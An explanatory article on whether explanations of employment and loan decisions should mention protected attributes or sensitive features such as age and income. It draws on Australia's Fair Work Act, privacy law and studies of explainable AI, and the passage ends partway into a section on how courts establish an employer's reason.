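# Protected attributes and sensitive features: when should an explanation of a decision name them?

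## Using a feature, disclosing it and mentioning it

An explanation of a decision is an account, usually addressed to the person affected, of why an employer, lender or public agency made it. Explanations often have to deal with personal characteristics like age, health or income, because decisions often depend on them. Anti-discrimination law prohibits using some characteristics as reasons for certain decisions. Whether to mention a characteristic in a letter or phone call is a separate question, which people who build decision software have to settle in advance.

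Two refusals show the difference. The first is an invented case from *Protection from discrimination at work*, a guidance page by Australia's workplace regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman. Dimitri, an experienced barista of 57 with excellent references, applies for a job at a coffee shop. The manager asks his age, and rings the next day to say that the shop wants a "younger, fresher look" and has hired a 17-year-old with fewer qualifications. This is discrimination, and would be even if the manager had put it more kindly.

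The other refusal comes from an experiment on loans. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked people to play a loan officer and rank three explanations for a borrower called Evan, whom a credit-scoring algorithm had turned down because of his income. Two of the three suggested ways for Evan to earn more, such as changing his job, finding a second one or getting a promotion. A lender may take income into account, so the reason is unobjectionable, but many participants still found the advice condescending or impolite.

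### Features and kinds of explanation

A feature is a piece of information about a person or case that a decision system takes as input. Evan's income is a feature, and so is Dimitri's age once the manager has asked for it. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that a particular law forbids, with some exceptions, as a reason for certain decisions. Which characteristics are protected depends on the law. The Ombudsman's page lists seventeen for the federal Fair Work Act, including race, age, pregnancy and political opinion. Australian states and territories have their own lists, and Not-for-profit Law's *Discrimination in recruiting employees* (2026), a guide for charities and community groups, warns organisations that work across borders that refusing someone on a particular ground may be unlawful in one state but not in another.

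A feature is sensitive in a given setting if mentioning it there is likely to hurt, embarrass or offend the person addressed, whether or not the decision-maker may lawfully use it. For example, most people can read their own income on a tax form without discomfort, but may feel differently when they see it in a refusal.

A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute, as career gaps are with childcare. Proxies make it hard to keep an attribute out of a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that software can infer age, gender and socio-economic status from shopping patterns, so deleting the age column does not ensure that age has no influence. The paper concludes that designers must collect the attribute they want to exclude in order to check for proxies, and that the law must allow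 them to.

Explanations differ in how much they say about a feature. For Evan's loan, three kinds might run as follows:

- Feature-based, naming the features that mattered: "We refused your application because of your income."
- Contrastive (also called counterfactual), saying how a feature would have had to differ: "If your income had been above $42,000, we would have approved the loan."
- Directive, telling the person what to do as well: "If your income had been above $42,000, we would have approved the loan; you could reach that by taking a second job."

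In the loan study Singh and colleagues also put this formally. A model is a function f that takes a person's features x and returns a result y, here a refusal. To build a contrastive explanation, a program looks for another set of features c that makes the sum

loss(f(c), y′) + |x − c|

as small as possible, where y′ is the result the person wanted. The loss is large if c would still lead to a refusal, and |x − c| grows as c moves away from the person's real features, so the search settles on a nearby case with a better outcome. A directive explanation adds π, a set of actions that lead from x to c or at least make c more likely. The actions may fail, and they may cost one person far more than another.

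The notation helps show why the longer explanations are riskier. A feature-based explanation states an entry in x. A contrastive one gives how far the person fell short, and with π the lender advises the person on how to live. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated directive explanations, which give such advice, as more actionable than counterfactual ones. But the formula doesn't indicate which features are hurtful to mention or unlawful to use, so if a model takes age as an input, the search may well return a c in which the applicant is ten years younger.

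### Three questions

Discussions of "using" personal characteristics tend to run three questions together. May the feature influence the decision? Must the decision-maker disclose its influence to anyone, whether the affected person, the public or a reviewer (someone who checks decisions, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court)? And is it appropriate to mention the feature to this person, in this way? An answer to one of them does not fix the others, as a few cases show:

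- Lawful to use, yet awkward to mention: Evan's income.
- Unlawful to use, yet better mentioned than hidden: Dimitri's age. Had the manager kept quiet, the shop would have treated him no better, and he would have lost his best evidence.
- Lawful to weigh, with or without a duty to explain: in the United States a judge who hands down a criminal sentence must give reasons, whereas nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note.
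- Disclosed to the public, with the wording to the individual still open: a lender's privacy policy.

The last case is about to become common in Australia. From 10 December 2026, organisations must include information in their privacy policies if a computer program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator. The requirement may also cover ordinary software and decisions in which a person has the final word, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. A lender could meet it with a few paragraphs on its website, but would still have to decide what to tell Evan.

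### Used or not, mentioned or not

If we set aside disclosure to reviewers for now, there are four combinations, because a feature either influenced the decision or did not, and the letter to the affected person either mentions it or does not. Each combination can go wrong in a different way.

In both opening cases, the decision used a feature and the explanation mentioned it. Such an explanation may reveal an unlawful reason, as the coffee shop's did, or state a lawful one in a way that hurts. It can also be lawful and polite but useless. A borrower who learns that a clean record over the past five years would have secured the loan cannot undo the defaults. Often, though, the explanation has none of these problems. The Ombudsman's page gives the example of Lisa, a 17-year-old whom a bar rejects in writing because she is too young to serve alcohol legally. It is hard to see how the bar could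 have explained its decision without mentioning her age.

A feature can be used in a decision without being mentioned. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an e-learning company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which the company denied. HR Dive reported that one applicant gave her real birth date and was immediately rejected, then submitted the same details with a more recent birth date about a day later and was offered an interview. The different results suggested that age was the reason, but few applicants will think to apply twice.

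Such omissions need not be deliberate. Some methods for generating explanations search only among features that a person can change, because advice about other features would be wasted. If a lender's model penalises older applicants and its explanation software uses such a method, the letter will mention income or debts but not age. The applicant may learn correctly that a higher income would have changed the decision, but never that age counted against them. Tact can have a similar effect where the feature is lawful. If a lender leaves out Evan's income to spare his feelings, he has to guess why he was refused, and he may spend a year paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with the decision.

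An explanation can also mention a feature that the decision did not use. Peter, another of the Ombudsman's invented employees, uses a wheelchair and works in marketing. He keeps making mistakes after extra training, so his employer moves him to administrative tasks. The reason is his performance, so this is not discrimination. Suppose the letter telling him about the move also mentions his disability. If it gives the disability as a reason, the letter is false and makes a lawful decision look unlawful. If it says the disability played no part, one can call that statement a non-discrimination disclaimer. The disclaimer may reassure Peter, or it may make him suspect discrimination for the first time. The employer could also believe the disclaimer and be mistaken, if the decision relied on a proxy for disability.

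A false reason also does practical harm, because a letter that names a feature the system ignored leads its reader to try to fix the wrong thing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to have what they call counterfactual faithfulness, which means that if people are told income decided the matter and their income then rises, they should be able to expect a different decision.

Neither using a feature nor mentioning it is mostly safe, but it can cause two problems. First, some features should count. A lender that never looked at the applicant's credit report has decided on incomplete information, and a letter that doesn't mention the report gives no hint of the gap. Second, leaving a feature out of the explanation doesn't show whether it counted. An applicant whose rejection doesn't mention age cannot tell whether the employer ignored it or acted on it.

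Telling them apart requires testing the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the obvious way, which is to submit the same case again with only the suspect feature changed and see whether the outcome changes. The iTutorGroup applicant did this by hand. The test works best when the feature is an explicit input, like a date of birth. If the system infers age from a graduation year or from purchases, changing the birth date alone may not change the outcome, and the system would wrongly pass. Images are even harder to test, because a tester checking whether gender affects the outcome needs a second face that matches the first in every other respect.

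### Where the distinction was stated for AI

*LEx* (Singh, Cheong and colleagues, 2021), a short position paper for a workshop on explainable AI, distinguishes sensitive features from legally protected ones. It defines sensitivity as a person's emotional responsiveness to an explanation or to a feature in it, and notes that a sensitive feature "may be legal, but inappropriate". For the legal side, a footnote refers readers to the Fair Work Ombudsman's guidance on discrimination. The paper adds that sensitivity varies between people, so a reference to ethnic background may strongly affect a member of a minority but hardly affect someone from the dominant culture.

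The distinction is sound, but the paper offers little evidence about where to draw it. It includes no experiment on the question, relying instead on earlier studies, chiefly the one with Evan, and it lists what makes an attribute sensitive for an individual as an open problem. Its table of examples also blurs the distinction somewhat, because two of the three highly sensitive cases, an automated hiring decision and a refusal of bail, involve protected features or something correlated with them. Income, which can be legal to use but tactless to mention, appears only in a worked loan example that sorts explanations by how much they say.

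### Privacy law's list of "sensitive information"

Privacy statutes also classify some personal data as "sensitive information", but the category doesn't cover everything people are sensitive about. According to OAIC's *What is personal information*, the category in Australia's federal Privacy Act includes racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation, criminal record, health and genetic information, and some biometric information. It does not include age, sex or income.

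The privacy categories overlap with anti-discrimination law because people who get hold of such facts can use them to do harm. The Australian Law Reform Commission, which reviews federal law, noted in its *Background* that the categories correlate "in general terms" with the grounds of discrimination, and that race, religion and political opinion are also grounds on which refugees claim asylum. OVIC's *IPP 10* (2019), guidance from the information commissioner of the state of Victoria, lists discrimination as one of the most obvious risks. The statutes address that risk by restricting who may collect the information and what they may do with it afterwards. They don't cover how to word a letter to the person the information describes.

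*Key Concepts* (2019), published by Victoria's regulator, OVIC, uses the term "delicate information" for information that the person concerned would probably want more carefully protected, whether or not it falls into one of the nine categories of sensitive information in the Victorian statute. Membership of a professional association is legally sensitive, for example, but a member may not mind who knows it. Financial records are not legally sensitive, but many people guard them closely. Delicate information is the closest concept in these guidelines to a sensitive feature, but it concerns who gets to know a fact, and Evan and his lender both already know his income.

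Set side by side, the federal lists and social sensitivity diverge in almost every direction:

| Feature | Protected attribute (Fair Work Act) | "Sensitive information" (Privacy Act) | Likely to hurt in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Age | Yes | No | Depends on the job and the wording |
| Criminal record | No | Yes | Often |
| Professional association membership | No | Yes | Seldom |
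| Income | No | No | Often |

The last column is a judgement about typical cases, and the legal columns apply only to these two statutes. Some Australian jurisdictions, for example, protect people with an irrelevant criminal record. Under Canada's federal privacy law for business, any personal information can be sensitive depending on the context, and financial data generally is, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC issues Interpretation Bulletin on sensitive information* (2022).

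Australia's list of sensitive information may grow. A draft bill would add "500-metre location data", according to Rijo (2026), *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 18 September and describes the bill as still subject to further consideration by the government. Most people would not mind seeing their neighbourhood named in a refusal letter, but someone who has suppressed their address for fear of a stalker (OVIC's example) might well.

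## Income in a loan refusal: lawful to use, awkward to discuss

Lenders may lawfully consider income, so Evan's refusal mostly separates social sensitivity from legal protection, as long as income isn't a proxy for a protected attribute. The evidence on how people react to such refusals comes from a few small experiments about invented borrowers. Researchers drew on two of them, from 2018 and 2021, to propose a general framework for deciding how much an explanation should include.

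### Fifteen loans, three explanations each

Singh and colleagues studied whether people prefer explanations that tell them how to act. They used records from Lending Club, an American lending company, to train a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to estimate the chance of a default. They then picked fifteen customers, six whose loans the model had approved and nine whose loans it had refused, and wrote a short scenario about each. To find the threshold for each explanation, they tried different values on a dashboard until the decision changed.

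Every scenario came with three explanations. One gave the threshold without advice, another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general aim, such as reducing total debt. The version without advice contained filler because participants might otherwise have chosen an explanation by its length.

Seventy workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took part. Each played the loan officer, ranked the explanations for all fifteen customers from most to least suitable, and gave reasons for the top choices. The researchers excluded sixteen people whose answers suggested that they had not engaged with the task. The remaining 54 supplied 810 rankings, with these first choices:

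| First choice | All 15 scenarios | The nine refusals | Evan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific advice | 396 (49%) | 265 (55%) | 20 (37%) |
| General advice | 214 (26%) | 123 (25%) | 15 (28%) |
| No advice | 200 (25%) | 98 (20%) | 19 (35%) |

The overall figures include approved loans, for which advice can be odd. Ashley's loan was approved, for example, and her advice explained that she could ruin her credit rating by missing card payments for six months. Among refusals alone, participants ranked specific advice first more than half the time. The 810 rankings come from only 54 people, so they are not independent, but a test comparing each participant's totals found the same preference.

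The advice was most popular in Julie's case. The algorithm refused her loan because her debt-to-income ratio was 52% and the threshold was 33%. Of the 54 participants, 38 preferred the version that told her she could get below the threshold by paying off her car loan.

### What people disliked about Evan's letter

Evan earned $30,000, had been in work for five years and had a poor credit rating (E, on a scale from A to F). He had applied for a loan of $12,500 over 60 months at 17.5% interest. Each version of his letter gave his income as the reason and $42,000 as the threshold. One version contained no advice, the specific version added the suggestions about a promotion or another job, and the general version added the advice to "find approaches to increase your income".

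First choices split almost evenly, and the specific advice divided people most. Twenty participants ranked it first and 26 ranked it last, far more than ranked it last in any other scenario. One of those who found it condescending wrote that getting a better job is "easier said than done". Another pointed out that Evan might be unable to earn more, and liked the plain version because it "doesn't try to get into Evan's personal life". Another complaint was that the advice was unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic.

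Singh and colleagues took their suggestions from ordinary financial advice websites, where people presumably read them without taking offence. It seems to matter that here the lender gives the advice unasked, while refusing the loan. Telling a man who earns $30,000 to get a better job also implies that he hasn't thought of it. The researchers suggested that some features may be "semi-protected", meaning that people can change them but don't like being told to.

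The complaints were about the career tips, and the participants who made them preferred a letter that gave Evan the exact threshold. Every version named income as the reason for the refusal, so participants could not choose a letter that omitted it. The study therefore gives some reason to leave out unrequested advice on earning more, but hardly any to leave out income. Mentioning a low income without advice may well upset applicants too, but the experiment could not detect that.

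The study also can't separate the effect of income from the effect of the size of the gap. Evan needed a 40% raise, but a borrower who was $500 short might have welcomed a hint about extra shifts. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the nine included only one refusal of this kind. Their participants played the officer who delivers the bad news, and nobody in the study was actually refused a loan. The researchers collected no information on who the participants were and described their analysis of the written reasons as preliminary.

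The published version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* in 2023. Singh and colleagues report two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, covering employee satisfaction as well as credit. They again found that people preferred directive explanations to contrastive ones and concluded that the right choice depends on the recipient and the context. The counts for Evan come from the 2021 preprint.

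### Dignity and the style of an explanation

Complaints about tone had come up before. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked how explanations affect people's sense that an automated decision is just. They interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases involving loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every case ended badly for the person concerned.

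The explanations came in four styles. Some listed how much each input had affected the decision. Contrastive explanations gave a change in an input that would have altered the result. Some described a similar past customer, and others gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or income level.

Several interviewees objected to the automation itself. One thought it impersonal for a machine to decide on a promotion, and another called the system rude. The phrase in the title came from someone who complained that a percentage took no account of the man's actual ability.

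The interviews are mixed on income. One participant approved of a refusal that told a borrower he would have succeeded with £2,000 more income or by asking for a smaller loan. This person said the right thing was to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another found the exact figures in some explanations "mean" because she couldn't see why the cut-off should be so specific. Contrastive explanations can therefore offend too, although in these interviews they could also make a refusal easier to accept.

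Binns and colleagues followed up with two online experiments. In one, 325 people saw either a single style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and with a few exceptions the style made no significant difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. Style did matter in this experiment, and decisions seemed least just when the explanation described a similar past customer. Someone with a single refusal letter is more like the people in the larger experiment, though a borrower who applies to several lenders may well compare their explanations.

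Neither experiment measured dignity. The researchers dropped questions about respectful treatment because people in early trials had trouble applying them to a computer in a made-up story. The evidence on dignity therefore consists of remarks by some of the 19 interviewees, who were on average 29 years old and lived in an affluent university city.

### Later tests of advice

For the later paper *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, several of the researchers behind Evan's scenario asked participants to imagine that they were the loan applicants and to rate, among other things, whether the information was "socially appropriate". The complaints about condescension were one reason for including that item. Among the 42 people who rated credit decisions, its ratings did not differ significantly between contrastive and directive explanations (p = 0.88). Both did differ from explanations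 that only showed a typical case from the data, so the item could detect differences.

This is evidence against a general rule that advice is ruder than a threshold. It is weaker evidence about income because the ratings combined several scenarios, so indifferent reactions to other advice could have hidden a strong dislike of career tips. With 42 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

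Some developers have made advice the default. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model that writes to applicants about loan decisions. The prompt specifies a polite, encouraging tone and, after a refusal, "specific, doable steps", with no exception for any feature. A letter written to this prompt could easily include the same advice for Evan to look for a second job, in a warmer tone.

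In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how 20 language models explained refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal under the rules. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, mentioned only the assets. A family that spent down its savings and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

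Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision, while the person goes on asking for the same thing. Suppose a refusal has several reasons R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, each a set of features that is sufficient for a refusal, and the explanation cites the features in a set C. Then

the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when C has at least one feature in common with every Rᵢ.

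If one of the reasons for a refusal involves none of the features the explanation cites, the person can change everything cited and still be refused. So when the reasons share no features, naming only one is never enough to show the person how to avoid a refusal, even if it is correct. Arunkumar V calculated how often a single reason falls short under seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits. In six of them, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons. The strongest commercial models did much better than the small ones, giving recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of such refusals.

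Sometimes there is nothing useful to advise. In 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons under the housing rules, no change one could reasonably ask of an applicant would reverse the decision. This figure counts every combination of circumstances equally, so it is not the share of real families in this position. Still, always prompting for doable steps will sometimes mean prompting for steps that don't exist.

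Thresholds can mislead too. If $42,000 is enough, Evan will assume that $45,000 is also enough. With a logistic regression he is right, because extra income always pushes the result in the same direction. With more complex models he could be wrong, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). Singh and colleagues had at least checked that a higher income would change Evan's result with everything else the same. A lender that skips this check could lead someone to take a second job and still be refused, which is much worse than sounding condescending.

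### The layers of explanation

Singh and colleagues turned the two early studies into a design procedure, the layers of explanation framework (LEx), in the same workshop paper that separated sensitive features from protected ones. Its premise, borrowed from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, is that whether an explanation is appropriate depends on the setting.

A designer asks three questions. Who will receive explanations? Why does each of these people need one? How should the system explain itself to them? The answer to the last question is one of four levels. The baseline is the bare decision, which for Evan would be "We have refused your loan." Layers 1, 2 and 3 are the feature-based, contrastive and directive explanations, and each layer includes what the lower ones contain. To choose between the levels, the designer considers the stakes, meaning how much the decision matters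 to the person (low, medium or high), and the sensitivity of the features (low or high). Singh and colleagues illustrate the six combinations with these cases:

| Stakes | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An anti-spam check blocks a new social media account | A shop recommends products based on a customer's purchases or demographics |
| Medium | Software grades a student's writing | An automated system decides on a job applicant "due to a protected feature" |
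| High | A business rule leads to the refusal of a small trader's loan | An accused person fails to get bail, for example because of a correlation with a protected feature |

The loan explanation is for the applicant, who wants to learn how to get approved in future. The baseline fails this purpose because Evan would not know what to change. An American lender also couldn't stop there, since it must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). Layer 1 tells Evan that income was the problem, but not whether he was $500 or $50,000 short. The paper's version also lists the variables' weights, which would mean little to most borrowers.

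With Layer 2, the applicant can judge whether he can reach the threshold. Layer 3 adds the advice that participants found condescending. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest stopping at Layer 2 unless the applicant asks for more. They would go straight to Layer 3 for an employee locked out of a work account after too many login attempts, because little is at stake and nobody minds the topic. That explanation would cover how to reset the account or how long to wait.

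The advice for the loan is sensible, but it depends on a narrow reading of "why", because an applicant may also want to know whether the lender made a mistake. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a test of whether consumers could spot wrong data or faulty logic behind a credit decision. According to the FCA, the method of explanation made a significant difference, and its effect varied with the type of error. Suppose a clerk had typed $30,000 when Evan really earned $50,000. If the refusal letter cited only his low income, he would be puzzled, but if it gave the $42,000 threshold, he would see at once that there was an error. This is a reason to include the threshold even if some people find it unkind.

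The framework also has no rule for how stakes should affect the choice of layer, though designers have to rate them. In the worked examples, the explanation stops at Layer 2 for a high-stakes decision with a sensitive feature and goes to Layer 3 for a low-stakes decision with a harmless one, so sensitivity alone could explain the difference. High stakes could be a reason to stop earlier or to go further. If a business needs the loan to survive, careless advice does more harm, but the owner also has more to lose from getting no advice.

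### Does a higher layer inherit the faults of a lower one?

According to Singh and colleagues, if one layer is insensitive, every higher layer will be too, because it refers to what the lower one contains. This would save designers work, since they could check the layers from the lowest up and stop at the first one that seemed inappropriate.

The argument holds if "insensitive" means the message contains something hurtful. If the figure of $42,000 hurts Evan, another sentence about second jobs will not remove it. But people react to the whole message, and a later sentence can change how an earlier one comes across. A letter that calls Evan's income too low may sound like a verdict on him. If it then offers him a smaller loan, the same words are part of a negotiation. The interviewee who wanted lenders to give alternatives was responding to an explanation that combined the two.

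The case of Paul, another customer in the loan study, shows how the rule can lead a designer to stop too early. He earned $35,000, not much more than Evan, and wanted $20,000 over 60 months to start a small business. The algorithm refused because of the amount and the term. The specific advice was to reapply for $8,000 over 36 months, and 33 of the 54 participants put it first. The letter never mentions Paul's income. A designer who had started from income, found the threshold too sensitive and stopped would not have reached this advice. Inheritance makes sense only if every layer uses the same feature, but a refusal often has more than one true contrastive explanation. If a smaller loan would have been approved for Evan too, his lender could have told him so without mentioning his career, as long as the law allowed the lender to leave out his income.

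In Evan's rankings, 18 participants put the version without advice last. They were judging which explanation was most suitable, so some of them may have found that version polite but unhelpful. Their rankings therefore do not clearly add to the evidence against the rule. To test inheritance properly, researchers would have to ask about tact separately at each layer.

The ordering also doesn't help us judge silence. An employee who gets no reason for missing a promotion may well feel more slighted than one who gets an awkward reason, yet the baseline, a bare refusal, looks like the safest choice because it mentions no feature that could hurt.

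### Guessing how a stranger will feel

A designer using the framework has to judge how sensitive a feature will be for people they have never met. Singh and colleagues warn designers from a dominant culture to set aside what they think they know from their own lives. They recommend the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls published in 1971. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not, so that nobody could favour their own group. Behind this veil, the designer of Evan's letter would not know whether they themselves would be a well-paid engineer or someone earning $30,000.

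Rawls's veil of ignorance helps against bias, but it doesn't supply missing information. Rawls allowed the people behind it to know general facts about society and human psychology, which are the facts a designer lacks here.

If the loan officers' rankings are a rough guide to what people want, over a third would want the specific advice most and nearly half would want it least. Someone who didn't know which group they were in might choose the plain letter with an offer of advice on request. Rawls's principle of making the worst outcome as good as possible supports the same choice if an insult is the worst that can happen. But missing the advice may be worse than an insult for a borrower who would never have thought of asking for less money.

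Designers may misjudge which changes borrowers would prefer to make. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) weighted income, credit score, loan amount, employment and education by how hard they thought each was to change. They showed 20 people pairs of proposals for getting a rejected loan approved. In every pair, the researchers' weights favoured one proposal, while the other was closer to the applicant's present situation if all features counted equally. Participants chose the proposal that the weights favoured only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

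The participants also disagreed. Two put the loan amount at the same end of their rankings, but one placed the credit score right next to it and the other placed the credit score at the opposite end. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, which most designers would not expect.

After a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues built a model that learns from each person's own choices. It was 84% accurate at predicting which proposal people preferred. So prediction can work once someone has answered a series of questions, but a lender writing its first refusal letter to a customer doesn't have those answers.

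Language models may not be able to replace people in studies of how applicants respond to loan explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini as a substitute for human participants in studies of explanations. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.90 or more with people's on four tasks, but only 0.50 on willingness to follow loan advice. The researchers had to rebuild the loan task from other data because the original materials were unavailable, which may explain part of the lower correlation. Stronger models than GPT-5 mini also now exist.

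How people would feel is probably harder to predict than what they would be willing to do, because it depends on their state when they open the letter as well as on their character. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) cites experiments in which people with low arousal felt less need for an explanation, while people with high arousal were more inclined to take advice from one.

A designer can still predict that career advice in a loan refusal will please some people and annoy others. The lender has to ask Evan to find out how he would feel about it. Singh and colleagues proposed a dialogue for this reason in the loan study, though they noted that it requires people to reveal more about themselves. A simpler version is to offer advice on request, so that the borrower only has to reveal that he wants it.

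### A job refusal "due to a protected feature"

The job applicant in the framework's table is a harder case than Evan. Suppose the coffee shop that turned Dimitri down for being 57 had used the layers to write to him. He is the recipient, and the purpose is to help him understand the result or do better next time. In Layer 1, the shop would tell him that it rejected him because of his age, which is hurtful. In Layer 2, it would tell him that he would have got the job if he had been much younger. It would have nothing to put in Layer 3. Since the lowest layer is insensitive, the rule of inheritance excludes the others, and the shop falls back on the baseline of telling him that his application was unsuccessful.

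The shop would have followed the procedure correctly and hidden an unlawful reason from the person most likely to challenge it. But someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know whether they would be the manager or Dimitri, would surely want Dimitri to learn the reason. Real applicants seem to want this kind of information too. According to *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), they are interested in the main factors the employer used and in the characteristics of the people who got the job.

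In the framework's defence, the table only sorts examples by stakes and sensitivity. It is sometimes lawful to refuse someone because of a protected attribute, as when the bar rejects 17-year-old Lisa, and then the layers can help with the wording. An employer could also include an auditor among the people who receive explanations, and give them the full reason. But the procedure doesn't require this, and none of its three questions is about whether the decision-maker was allowed to use the feature.

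Later research has the same omission. In a user study for *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank rejects Cora's application for a $14,318 loan. One of the two possible replies tells her that the bank would have refused even $1,397 "because your Age is 57". Participants had to judge which reply was more useful to the customer, but not whether the bank should tell her this or should have considered her age at all.

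The fix is to ask first whether the employer was legally allowed to use the feature. If it wasn't, it has to reconsider the decision, and a more tactful letter isn't enough. For Dimitri, that means starting with the Fair Work Act's provisions on age.

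## Age, pregnancy and disability under Australia's Fair Work Act

The Fair Work Act 2009 is Australia's main federal employment statute. Under section 351, an employer must not act against a worker or job applicant because of certain personal characteristics. The section contains no rule about whether or how to explain a decision. Explanations still matter, because a court deciding why an employer acted will look at what the employer wrote at the time.

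### What section 351 prohibits

To breach the section, an employer must take "adverse action" against someone, and must do so because of a listed attribute. In the version in force on 28 March 2026, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), the list covers:

- race, colour, national extraction and social origin
- sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and intersex status
- pregnancy, breastfeeding, marital status and family or carer's responsibilities
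- age, and physical or mental disability
- religion and political opinion
- subjection to family and domestic violence.

Older judgments quote a shorter list of protected attributes. Parliament added breastfeeding, gender identity and intersex status in 2022, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Strengthening protections against discrimination*, and later added family and domestic violence. Some states and territories also protect accommodation status, immigration status or the use of sign language, as Not-for-profit Law notes, and Victoria protects physical features.

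For a job applicant, adverse action means refusing to hire them or offering them discriminatory terms. For an employee, it includes dismissing them, changing their position to their disadvantage, and treating them differently from colleagues. Threatening to do any of these also counts. An employer with a lawful reason for rejecting someone does not breach section 351 by stating it rudely in the rejection letter, because rude wording is not adverse action.

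Section 351 has three exceptions. An employer may act because of the inherent requirements of the particular job, meaning its essential requirements. A religious institution may act against a staff member in good faith to avoid injuring the religious susceptibilities of its followers. The section also does not apply to action that is "not unlawful" under the anti-discrimination law in force where the employer acts.

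The last exception is the hardest to apply because it brings in the exceptions from twelve other statutes, four federal and eight from the states and territories. *It's a Discrimination Law Julia, But Not As We Know It*, an academic critique, calls these provisions a "near-incoherent collection" and says Parliament presumably did not intend the result. A Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paper on reform covers the exception, but the exception was still in the Act in March 2026.

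### The Ombudsman's five examples

The Fair Work Ombudsman illustrates the section with five invented people. Three of them, Dimitri, Lisa and Peter, have already appeared here.

| Person | Decision | What the employer told them | Discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri, 57 | Coffee shop doesn't hire him | It wants a "younger, fresher look" | Yes |
| Sally, pregnant | Advertising firm keeps her off a training course | She can't attend because she is pregnant | Yes |
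| Isabella, experiencing domestic violence | Real estate company doesn't hire her | The example mentions no explanation | Yes |
| Lisa, 17 | Bar doesn't hire her | She is under 18 and can't legally serve alcohol | Unlikely |
| Peter, wheelchair user | Employer moves him to administrative tasks | He needs more training | No |

Dimitri and Lisa are both told that they were rejected because of their age, but only Dimitri's rejection is unlawful. Lisa is too young to serve alcohol legally, which the bar job requires, whereas Dimitri can work in a coffee shop at 57. If Lisa had applied to wash dishes somewhere she would never handle alcohol, the same letter would probably have been an admission of discrimination.

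Dimitri's rejection would have been unlawful even with politer wording. Isabella's case involves no hurtful explanation, but the decision is unlawful because the manager, Caitlyn, assumes that someone in Isabella's situation would be unreliable.

Sally's manager had invited all the account managers to the course and changed his mind only about her, after she announced her pregnancy. He may have thought he was being considerate, and missing a course is a much smaller loss than missing a job, but he still treated her differently from her colleagues because she was pregnant.

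Whether the change to Peter's duties was discrimination depends entirely on his employer's reason for it. The Ombudsman says it would most likely be discrimination if his duties had changed because of his disability. His new duties, and perhaps the letter about training, would be the same either way.

### One prohibited reason is enough

Employers often have several reasons for a decision, and under section 360 an employer acts for a prohibited reason if it is one of those reasons. If the coffee shop preferred the 17-year-old partly for being free at weekends and partly for being young, it would still have acted for a prohibited reason. But courts require the prohibited reason to be "substantial and operative", so a passing thought about Dimitri's age would not be enough.

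Under section 361, if someone alleges in court that an employer acted for a prohibited reason, the court presumes that it did unless the employer proves otherwise. Dimitri would still have to establish the basic facts, such as his age and the refusal, but not what the manager was thinking. The employer would have to show that age was probably not among its substantial reasons. The presumption doesn't apply when a court is deciding whether to make a temporary order (an interim injunction).

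This rule began as a protection for union members. Attorney-General Billy Hughes defended an early version in 1914, arguing that employers could otherwise escape liability too easily. In a 1976 case, Justice Mason explained that the reason for a dismissal lies "peculiarly within" the employer's knowledge.

So an uninformative letter protects an employer in court less than one might expect. If Dimitri's rejection had read only "your application was unsuccessful", he could still have sued, and the shop would still have had to prove its reason. But an applicant who never suspects discrimination won't sue for it, so the presumption doesn't help them.

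### How a court finds the actual reason

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, gave the leading decision on the word "because" in *Board of Bendigo Regional Institute of Technical and Further Education v Barclay* (2012), a case about a trade union official. It concerned section 346, which protects union members and officers and has the same wording and presumption as section 351.

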